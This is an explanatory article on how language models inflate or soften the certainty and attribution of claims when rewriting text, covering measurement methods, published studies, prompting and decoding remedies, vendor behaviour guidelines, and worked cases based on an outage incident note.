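Suppose a tester collects 100 rewrites of different notes. The judge finds that 20 inflate certainty, 20 deflate it and 60 keep it. If each inflation counts as +1 and each deflation as −1, the average shift is

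(20 − 20) / 100 = 0.

A report that gave only this average would make the model look perfect. But the certainty distortion rate, which counts changes in both directions, is

(20 + 20) / 100 = 40%.

With only 100 rewrites, the rate is also imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.10,

or roughly 30% to 50%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many rewrites.

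The apparent balance between inflation and deflation is even less certain, because it rests on only 40 changed rewrites. The same calculation gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 65% for the share of changes that inflated certainty, so the model could inflate certainty almost twice as often as it deflates it, or the reverse.

The interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge detects 95% of real changes and reports a change in 13% of unchanged pairs, as the early version did on the matched sets. If the true distortion rate is *p*, the expected result is

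0.95*p* + 0.13(1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 0.40 gives *p* ≈ 0.33, so about 33 of the 100 rewrites would really be distorted. This is only an illustration, because the judge probably misses more of the subtle changes in ordinary rewrites than it did in sentences edited to differ. It still shows why a tester should measure false alarms before comparing two models whose rates are a few points apart.

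The calculation also assumes that the 100 rewrites are independent. If they come from 25 notes, each rewritten for four audiences, a note that is easy to distort may produce four errors, and the true interval will be wider. The tester can allow for this by repeatedly drawing 25 notes at random with replacement, keeping all four rewrites of each note together, and recalculating the rate each time.

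### Asking readers what they learned

Judges and score sheets describe the wording. A comprehension check tests whether people understand the claims correctly after reading a rewrite. For the incident note, readers could answer these questions:

- Is the cause of the outage confirmed?
- Who thinks the release exhausted the database connections?
- Does anyone disagree?
- How strongly does the author want to stop Friday releases?

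Each question should include "not stated in the text" as an option. The last question is meant to catch rewrites that weaken a firm view. If the test covered only the suspected cause, it would reward excessive caution.

Each reader should see only one version, because someone who has read the original may answer from memory. Some should read the original, to show how many mistakes people make even without a rewrite. Suppose 90% of people who read the original know that the cause is unconfirmed, but only 55% of those who read the rewrite do. The rewrite has lowered understanding by 35 percentage points, even if a judge approves of its hedges. If both figures are 55%, the original was probably unclear too.

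The correct answers depend on what the rewrite was supposed to include. A faithful notice to customers can leave out Priya Shah's team and its suspicion, so the right answer to the second question is "the text doesn't say". The answer to "Is the cause confirmed?" should still be "no".

Asking readers who thinks what, and whether anyone has confirmed it, can catch errors that comparing individual claims misses, such as the heading "Root cause identified" above a hedged text. It can also show that a change of wording was harmless. If readers give the same answers after "suspects" becomes "believes", the tester has less reason to worry when the judge rates the rewrite "slightly more certain".

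## What reduces these errors?

Asking a model to preserve certainty reduces these errors, but no instruction that researchers have tested comes close to eliminating them. In the main experiment, three extra instructions removed about a fifth of the distortion in paraphrases and a third in news rewrites. Checking each rewrite against a list of the source's claims should catch more of them, although nobody seems to have tested that whole procedure on hedges and attributions.

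### Telling the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings:

1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

Averaged over the models, the share of paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Most of the improvement came before the third instruction, when the rates were already down to 42.8% and 47.3%. But at that stage, models writing news still inflated certainty 1.9 times as often as they deflated it, compared with 1.6 times under the original prompt. Only the third instruction made the two errors about equally common.

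This is probably because the first two instructions don't tell the model to keep hedges. A model can change "may cause" to "causes" without inventing anything, and it may treat the two as equivalent. General instructions probably keep the model closer to the source's wording, which prevents some errors in both directions.

In paraphrases, the third instruction cut inflation from about 25% to 19.4%, but deflation rose from about 18% to 21%. The balance therefore came partly from an increase in deflation, and about 40% of the rewrites still overstated or understated the certainty of their sources.

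Some of the remaining errors may come from the instruction to avoid copying phrases, which was still in the paraphrasing prompt. But the news prompt lacked that instruction and ended up with nearly the same error rate. The judge also counted slight differences, and some of those were probably false alarms. The researchers added each instruction on top of the earlier ones, so their results don't show how well the third would work alone.

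In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested a similar instruction on 1,200 hospital documents. Three models summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. The basic prompt contained only the task, while the guarded prompt also told the model to add no diagnoses and to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The researchers sorted the findings into five levels, including "probable" and "possible", and checked whether each finding that remained in the output kept its level.

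| Task | Model | Kept its level (basic → guarded) | Became a definite statement (basic → guarded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient rewrite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.6% → 43.4% | 45.0% → 40.1% |
| Patient rewrite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% → 46.1% | 42.7% → 37.0% |
| Patient rewrite | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8% → 47.7% | 42.8% → 34.4% |
| Clinician summary | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% → 62.5% | 41.9% → 24.6% |
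| Clinician summary | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% → 62.5% | 38.1% → 23.6% |
| Clinician summary | gpt-oss-120b | 44.4% → 56.2% | 37.9% → 29.3% |

The guarded prompt helped every model on both tasks, but it helped least in rewrites for patients, who are least able to notice a missing hedge. Models also kept more of the findings under the guarded prompt, so they didn't improve their scores simply by leaving more out. Excessive hedging stayed at about 2% or less under both prompts. The five levels are coarse, though, and would miss many of the slight changes Belem and colleagues counted.

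The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a rule-based program found the hedges in the source documents, and human reviewers judged only 82% of its extractions correct. Such a program can also miss hedges in everyday language, such as "we can't be sure", which would make the patient rewrites look worse than they are. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because it used the same measure for both.

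Neither study's instructions covered attribution. For the incident note, a user could add, "Keep who believes each claim, how sure they are, and what is unconfirmed or disputed." That wording is untested, but it lists everything the rewrite should preserve.

### Asking for accuracy

A vaguer request can increase these errors. Peters and Chin-Yee gave models three versions of a request to summarise scientific abstracts: a simple one, one that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one that told it not to "introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one.

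| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). An increase of that size would raise a model's rate of broad conclusions from 50% to about 66%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The step-by-step request had no significant effect overall, though it seems to have hurt DeepSeek and helped Llama.

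Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that asking models to avoid inaccuracies backfired in the same way as telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but nobody has tested this. A request to avoid "inaccuracies" also doesn't specify that the model should keep the past tense or the limits of the sample. That would explain why the request failed to help, but not why it made the results worse.

Belem and colleagues saw no such harm when they added a similar request, "Do not hallucinate." The results may differ because one study measured how broad the claims were and the other measured how certain they sounded. The studies also used different models and prompts. It seems safest to name the property that should stay the same (certainty, scope or attribution) rather than rely on a general request for accuracy.

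### Temperature

People who use a model through a programming interface can often set its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. If a model gives word *i* a probability *pᵢ* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

Lowering the temperature makes a model favour its most likely words more strongly. In the earlier example, a model replaced "suggests" with "shows" 60% of the time and with "indicates" 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the share for "shows" would rise to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At temperature 0, which is the same as greedy decoding, the model would always choose "shows".

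The two studies had conflicting results on whether lowering the temperature helps. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A model that wrote broad conclusions half the time at 0.7 would therefore write them about 19% of the time at 0. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend temperature 0 for important summaries. But in the tests by Belem and colleagues, greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0, made certainty distortion more common.

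The different measures could explain this on their own. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The drug may have reduced strokes in these patients."

| Rewrite | Broader? | More certain? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced strokes in these patients. | No | Yes |
| The drug may reduce strokes. | Yes | No |

If a lower temperature produced more rewrites like the first and fewer like the second, both studies would be right.

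The tasks may matter too. A model summarising an abstract can reuse its concluding sentence, and at temperature 0 that may often be the model's most likely choice. Belem and colleagues asked for paraphrases that avoided the source's phrases, and for news stories, where the most likely verb may be "discovered". The settings also differed. Peters and Chin-Yee compared temperature 0 with 0.7, while Belem and colleagues compared it with temperature 1 and a rule that excluded the least likely words.

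Differences between models are a weaker explanation. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and it had the largest rise in certainty distortion when it always chose the most likely word. But Peters and Chin-Yee report the effect of temperature for all their models combined, so their figure doesn't show how Llama responded.

To learn how temperature affects these errors, someone needs to score the same rewrites for both scope and certainty at several temperatures. Until then, temperature 0 is a poor safeguard for hedges. Du and colleagues used it throughout, and with the basic prompt their models still turned about two in five of the surviving findings into definite statements.

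### Tools that cite passages

Some tools, such as NotebookLM, link each statement in an answer to a passage in the user's documents. Hagar and colleagues found unsupported statements in 13% of NotebookLM's responses about the TikTok ban, compared with 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini. They conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The 13% is two responses out of 15, and the other two tools together produced ten faulty responses out of 25. If all three were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because the tools answered the same five questions repeatedly, on one topic, and one person marked the errors. The tools also used different models and handled documents differently, so NotebookLM may have done better for reasons other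 than its citations.

NotebookLM also turned attributed opinions into general statements. A citation shows where a claim came from, but not who holds it or how firmly. A tool could write "The release exhausted the database connections" and link it to the sentence about Priya Shah's team. The link would be correct, but readers who didn't follow it would still think the cause was settled. Citations are most useful to readers who intend to check, because they make the original wording quick to find.

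### Comparing lists of claims

A more direct remedy is to write down what the rewrite must preserve and then check for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. List each claim in the source with its holder, firmness and status, and mark the claims that the audience needs.
2. Write the new version from the source and the list.
3. Make the same kind of list from the new version, without looking at the first list.
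4. Compare the lists, starting from the source's.
5. Repair the claims that changed, and check them again.

Suppose a model turns the incident note into this update for the support team: "Checkout was down for 43 minutes after the 14:02 release. It is thought that the release exhausted our database connections, though the vendor disputes this. I think we should stop Friday releases." The comparison would look like this:

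| Claim | In the note | In the update | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout failed for 43 minutes after the release | Author; no hedge; confirmed | The same | None |
| The release exhausted the connections | Shah's team; "suspects"; unconfirmed and disputed | Nobody named; "it is thought"; disputed | Restore the team, "suspects" and "not confirmed" |
| The team's explanation is wrong or unproven | Vendor; "disputes" | The same | None |
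| We should stop Friday releases | Author; "convinced" | Author; "think" | Restore "convinced" |

The corrected update would read: "Checkout was down for 43 minutes after the 14:02 release. Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted our database connections. This is not confirmed, and the vendor disputes it. I am convinced we should stop Friday releases."

The comparison has to start from the source's list because checking only the statements in a rewrite can miss what the model deleted, as Park and colleagues found with their stories. Listing the update's claims separately also helps, because a person who has just read "Priya Shah's team" in the note may not notice that the update omits the name.

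Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Du and colleagues tested the listing step by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages and asking it to quote the wording that signalled uncertainty and choose one of the five levels. It chose the correct level 78.4% of the time, and did slightly better when it saw several passages together. So the model could often recognise the kind of hedge it failed to keep when rewriting. Most of its difficulty was with "probable" and "possible", which is a good reason to list the source's own word instead of a level. The test did not cover whether the model could identify who held each claim.

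Belem and colleagues ran a small test of the judge they used on whole documents. In each of 20 documents, they altered the certainty of one sentence in several ways. The judge reliably found the clear changes, but the slight ones were ambiguous even to the researchers.

Evidence is mixed on whether models can make summaries more faithful by criticising and revising them. *MAMM-Refine* (2025) describes a procedure in which models detect errors in a summary, criticise them and revise the text. Using several different models made the procedure 7.7% better at choosing the more faithful of two candidates on one dataset and 3.2% better on another. But Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, found that asking a model to criticise and revise its own summaries did not make them more faithful, even after as many as 18 rounds. A general request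 to improve a text may give the model too little guidance. A request such as "Restore 'convinced' in the last sentence" is much narrower, but nobody appears to have compared how well the two kinds of request work for hedges.

A person can do all five steps for a short note in a few minutes. For a long report, it makes sense for a model to draw up the lists and a person to check the claims that readers will act on.

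### Choosing among several rewrites

Another approach is to generate several rewrites and keep the best. If each one had an independent 40% chance of altering a claim's certainty, the chance that at least one of three would preserve it would be

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

The real chance of getting at least one good rewrite is lower, because some claims are easier to distort than others. A model that always changes "suggests" to "shows" will produce nine bad rewrites out of nine. The method also needs some randomness, since the candidates would be nearly identical at temperature 0.

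Ri and colleagues tried this on summaries of one side's views in political articles. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries, and another model chose the one that best covered that side's main points without adding unsupported ones. Human annotators then measured what share of each summary's points the articles supported.

| Method | Supported points in the summary | Main points covered |
|---|---|---|
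| One summary | 64.2% | 34.7% |
| Best of nine | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| Model trained on such choices | 72.4% | 43.7% |

Choosing the best of nine improved support slightly and coverage more. The task is relevant to attribution because an unsupported point can credit one side with an opinion it rejects. But the scores did not measure hedges, so a summary could score well even if it made every opinion sound firmer.

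When a model produces several candidate rewrites, the rule for choosing among them matters as much as the number of candidates. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) describes a method that scores several summaries and reranks them, partly by how well they agree with one another. This can expose a random mistake but would miss one that most candidates share. If seven of nine rewrites delete "suspects", a vote among them would delete it too. To catch lost hedges and attributions, each candidate needs to be compared with the source.

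### Training

The last row of the table comes from training the model instead of filtering its output. Ri and colleagues had Llama generate summaries, scored them, and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones through direct preference optimisation. This worked better than choosing among nine summaries from the untrained model, and it needed no human labels.

Developers have also trained models to express uncertainty, but mostly the models' own. Eikema and colleagues added hedges to a model's sampled answers according to how much the samples varied, then trained the model on the hedged answers. This substantially narrowed the gap between how certain the answers sounded and how consistent they were, without making them less accurate. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a stronger model writes training answers at five levels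 of certainty.

Both methods are for answering questions. To rewrite faithfully, a model must be trained to match the source's certainty rather than its own. Du and colleagues propose using their hospital documents for this, either as training examples or with a reward for preserving uncertainty, but they have not yet tried it.

Developers could adapt Ri and colleagues' training method to score each rewrite on whether it keeps the holder, firmness and status of every claim. As in testing, they would need a scorer that does not prefer confident wording, and examples that include both firm and tentative claims. Otherwise, the training could reinforce the errors it is meant to remove.

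## What should a model do when it is asked for a more confident or simpler text?

All of those remedies are meant for users who want the source's level of certainty preserved. Sometimes a user asks for something that seems to conflict with that, such as a more confident version or one without caveats. The model then has to decide whose certainty the rewrite should express.

### Three views

On the strictest view, a rewrite must match the source's stance whatever the user asks for. People read a rewrite in place of the source, so they can't see that a hedge is missing. The model also usually has less information than the author. Here it has only a note of a few sentences, while the author was there for the outage. The rule gives sensible results for every claim in the incident note, but it prevents the author from using the model to update a claim. If the logs confirm the team's suspicion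 an hour later, the model would still have to refuse to remove the hedge.

The case for letting the author change the stance is that the text is theirs. A ghostwriter doesn't insist that a client stay as unsure as the first draft, and the client may know things that the draft leaves out. This argument works well for "I am convinced we should stop Friday releases", which the author may strengthen, soften or delete, but badly for the rest of the note. Only Priya Shah's team can decide how strongly it suspects the release, and only the vendor can withdraw its objection. Whether anyone has confirmed the cause depends on whether somebody has checked, so the author can't choose that either. The author can still write "I think the release exhausted the connections", which adds their own claim without altering the team's.

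A rewrite can also be judged by what its readers end up believing. An engineer may take "suspects" to mean a working hypothesis that someone will test by the evening, while a customer may hear an accusation, so keeping the verb can change what the reader believes. On this view, the new audience should come away with the belief that the evidence supports, even if none of the original wording survives. For customers, "We don't know yet what caused it" could then be the best replacement for everything in the note about the cause.

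The problem with this view is that somebody has to decide what the evidence supports. The incident note contains no logs or measurements, so a model that wrote "probably" would be replacing the team's opinion with its own. A narrower version of the view avoids this problem by requiring only that readers of the rewrite learn the same things about who believes what as readers of the source. The comprehension questions described earlier measure whether they do.

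The views conflict less than they seem to, because each applies to a different part of the note. Authors and the people they report should each have the final say on their own claims. A request for a change of style should not turn an unconfirmed claim into a confirmed one. Within those limits, a model can choose any wording the audience will understand correctly. The remaining practical problem is that someone who types "more confident" may have new information or may just dislike the tone.

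### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The current version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

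According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the Model Spec means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance so that users' preferences can decide how a response reads. But it kept a firmer rule about objectivity, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly ask a model to adopt a point of view, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

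In the new text, OpenAI also rejects both literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model can point out something the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made.

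The version of 27 October 2025, which later updates replaced, was more specific. By default, OpenAI (2025) told models not to mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Only an explicit instruction could lift this rule. For example, a user could ask for invented government statistics for a satirical article, since that user would not expect them to be true.

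The guideline on expressing uncertainty was weaker, because context alone could override it. It mostly concerned questions that a model answers for itself, but one example resembles the incident note. When a user asks why one company wants to acquire another, the model should mention the reports about the reason and add that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI marked as wrong both an answer that stated the reason as fact and one so full of doubt that the user learned nothing.

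Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so these rules probably still reflect what OpenAI wants, though their wording may have changed. Applying them to rewriting takes a further inference. A request to "make this sound confident" doesn't explicitly tell the model to mislead anyone, so a model following the 2025 rules should not turn a suspicion into a fact because of that request. An explicit instruction to mislead, such as "Tell customers we've found the cause, even though we haven't", would override the 2025 rule against lying. But OpenAI added that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies.

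### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* for its Claude models in January 2026. The rules described here come from the text as it stood in June.

Anthropic's most relevant example is about editing. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret the request "too liberally". The example doesn't mention hedges, but it supports keeping the stance of any text that a user wants restyled.

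Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude are stricter than OpenAI's but cover fewer kinds of statements. Claude should not express more or less confidence in its beliefs than it has, or create false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. These rules cover only sincere assertions, which are claims Claude makes as its own. A persuasive essay requested by a user is a performative assertion, which both sides know isn't a direct expression of Claude's views. Whether Claude should help someone mislead others is a separate question, which Anthropic treats as a matter of avoiding harm. The answer depends on factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects.

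A customer notice about the outage would presumably count as the shop's statement, so the rules on harm would matter more than the rules on honesty. A false explanation of a 43-minute outage would do limited damage, but the same error in a notice about a contaminated medicine could injure people. When Claude describes its edits to the user, it is speaking for itself, so the honesty rules apply in full. If it has deleted "suspects", it would be false to say "I've kept your meaning and only changed the tone".

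Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. This suggests that deleting a hedge when the user asked only for a shorter text is worse than deleting it on request. Most of the failures measured in earlier sections were changes that nobody had requested.

Both documents describe intended behavior. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude.

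### Six cases

The table applies this to the incident note. The recommendations follow from the division of authority described above, and go beyond anything the two companies have published.

| Request or situation | What the model should do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "Make this sound confident" | Comply on tone and keep the stance | We should stop Friday releases. Checkout failed for 43 minutes after the 14:02 release. Priya Shah's team suspects it exhausted the database connections. This is not confirmed, and the vendor disputes it. |
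| "Cut the caveats for customers" | Choose other wording, leaving out the uncertain claim as well | Sorry, checkout was down for 43 minutes. |
| A hedge that is only politeness | Comply and cut it | "I just wonder if we might perhaps stop Friday releases" becomes "We should stop Friday releases." |
| Room for one line | Comply, with fewer claims | Checkout down 43 min after 14:02 release; cause unconfirmed |
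| "Say Priya's team has concluded it was the release" | Ask whether the team has changed its mind | Unless it has, the rewrite keeps "suspects". |
| A later message suggests the hedge is out of date | Comply with the original request and flag the message | The rewrite keeps "not confirmed", and the model tells the user about the message. |

A model can often make a text sound more confident without making its claims more certain. Putting the recommendation first and using short, direct sentences makes the note's author sound decisive. The model can do this and still keep the doubt about the cause. Readers may trust the recommendation more if the author is open about what nobody knows yet, though that is a guess.

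If the user replies, "No, say the release caused it," the model should ask whether anyone has confirmed the cause. If someone has, the model can write that, because the user has supplied new information. If nobody has but the user is sure, the model can write "I believe the release exhausted the database connections" and keep the vendor's objection. If the user wants to tell customers that the cause is confirmed when it isn't, the model should decline and offer a true sentence instead. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 rule on explicit instructions because the user can consent to a false sentence on their own behalf, but not on behalf of the customers who will read it.

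**No caveats.** The customer notice in the table also leaves out the 14:02 update, which the earlier faithful version mentioned. The sentence "Checkout was down for 43 minutes after our 14:02 update" is true, but without "We have not confirmed the cause", many customers would conclude that the update caused the outage.

The model can leave the update out for the shop because customers would not act on it. It should not drop lung disease from the radiology report's list of possible diagnoses, because the patient needs to know that the disease is possible but not certain. The model should put the caveat in simpler words, such as "This could be a lung disease, but it could also be something else", and tell the user why it kept the caveat.

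A model asked for a single line has to drop claims, and which ones it should drop depends on what the line is for. The version in the table suits a status page. For engineers looking for the fault, "Shah's team suspects release; unconfirmed, vendor disputes" shows in seven words who holds the view, how firmly they hold it, and that it is unconfirmed and disputed. For managers, the subject line could be "We should stop Friday releases". "Release takes down checkout" is shorter than any of these, but it states a cause that the note leaves open.

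When the user is reporting someone else's claim, such as one from Priya Shah's team, that team might have to defend whatever the rewrite attributes to it. If the model asks and the user says Priya confirmed her view that morning, the model can normally accept this and write that the team is now certain. It should still keep "not confirmed", because people can become certain without anyone having checked. It should also leave the words inside quotation marks unchanged.

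A later message can make a hedge look outdated. Suppose the model can see the rest of the email thread, and someone wrote two days after the note, "Logs show the connections ran out at 14:03." Replacing "suspects" with "confirmed" without telling the user would overstate the claim, because the message shows that the connections ran out but not whether the release was responsible. The change could also be wrong for simpler reasons, such as the message being about a different outage.

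Anthropic gives a similar example about programming. While fixing the bug a user asked about, Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but need not fix them. If a model remembers from its training that researchers later confirmed a tentative finding, it should be even more careful, because its memory may be wrong. If the rewrite goes directly into an automated system where nobody will see a separate message, the model can say in the text when the uncertainty applied: "When this note was written, the cause was unconfirmed."

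### Asking or flagging

A model that asked a question about every hedge would be tiresome. OpenAI advised in 2025 that a model should weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions. As a rough calculation, let *p* be the chance that the model's interpretation is wrong, *L* the time lost if it is, and *q* the time a question costs the user. Asking is worthwhile if

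*pL* > *q*.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has misunderstood "more confident", and that answering a clarifying question would take the user one minute. If the text is an internal draft that the user could correct in two minutes, the expected loss from not asking is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, so the model should write it without asking. If the text goes to every customer and a correction would take two hours, the expected loss is 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes, so the model should ask first.

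Flagging a hedge that was kept is better than asking about it first because the user gets a usable text straight away. The flag can be a single sentence, such as "I kept 'suspects' because the cause is unconfirmed; tell me if that has changed." Infobae describes a similar example in the new Spec, where a model helping someone compare job offers can use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

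The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited the AI's text, so a flag should probably come before the rewritten text, where a user who copies the result is more likely to read it.

### Redundant hedges

Many hedges should be cut. In *The Sense of Style*, Pinker (2014) criticises writers who habitually add words like "apparently" and "somewhat", and advises those who need to qualify a claim to spell out when it doesn't hold. "It would appear that the release may possibly have exhausted the connections" contains three hedges, yet a reader can't tell who has the doubts or why. "Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted the connections, but the vendor disputes it" shows who has the doubts and that there is a disagreement to look into.

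So the case for plain language is mostly an argument for better hedges. It is also a reason to use fewer, because readers who meet a hedge in every clause learn to skip them all, including the one that matters. A good editor corrects both excessive hedging and overconfident wording. OpenAI's notes on a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant describe cutting both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" from the model's answers.

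A rewriter can test whether a hedge is redundant by deleting it and checking whether the text still shows who holds the claim, how firmly they hold it, and whether it has been confirmed. One of the words in "may possibly" can usually be cut, but "This is not confirmed" has to stay even if the text already says "suspects".

Polite hedges are harder to judge because, as Hyland warned, they may also express real doubt. If the writer of "I just wonder if we might perhaps stop Friday releases" has said elsewhere that they are convinced, the model can safely remove the hedges. Without such evidence, the model can't tell whether the writer is shy or unsure. "I think we should stop Friday releases" is then a reasonable compromise, as long as the model mentions that it made the sentence firmer.

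### Do hedges put readers off?

Experiments give only limited support to the belief that readers find caveats boring or lose trust in a writer who admits doubt. This belief may be why someone asks a model to cut the caveats.

*Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution Without Lowering Interest* (Bott and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments in which people read news reports with and without caveats, such as a statement that more research was needed. The caveats made the findings seem more tentative, and there was no evidence that they made the stories less interesting.

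A reader can find a story interesting and still think less of its source. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Some participants read only a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming, while others also read a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

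A hedge should make readers trust a number somewhat less, because the number is uncertain. Losing trust in the source is a drawback, but the loss was small in these experiments. Neither study tested a company apologising to its customers, where admitting doubt might do more harm, or might be welcome.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The hedges expressed the tool's own uncertainty, so the result may not carry over to rewrites of other people's claims. If it does, naming who has the doubts could matter as much as keeping them, which would be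 another reason to prefer "Priya Shah's team suspects" to "it is thought".

Confident text can also persuade people without being more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence in the answers, even though the answers were no more likely to be right. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. A rewriter can have this kind of effect without adding "definitely", since people in the study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

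An author who worries about putting readers off can therefore keep the doubt and state it more precisely. If the source gives a range, the rewrite should keep the numbers, because experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that ranges reduce trust less than vague words do. The incident note gives no probability for the cause. A model should not replace "suspects" with "There is a 70% chance that the release exhausted the connections" to sound more exact, because nobody at the shop made that estimate.
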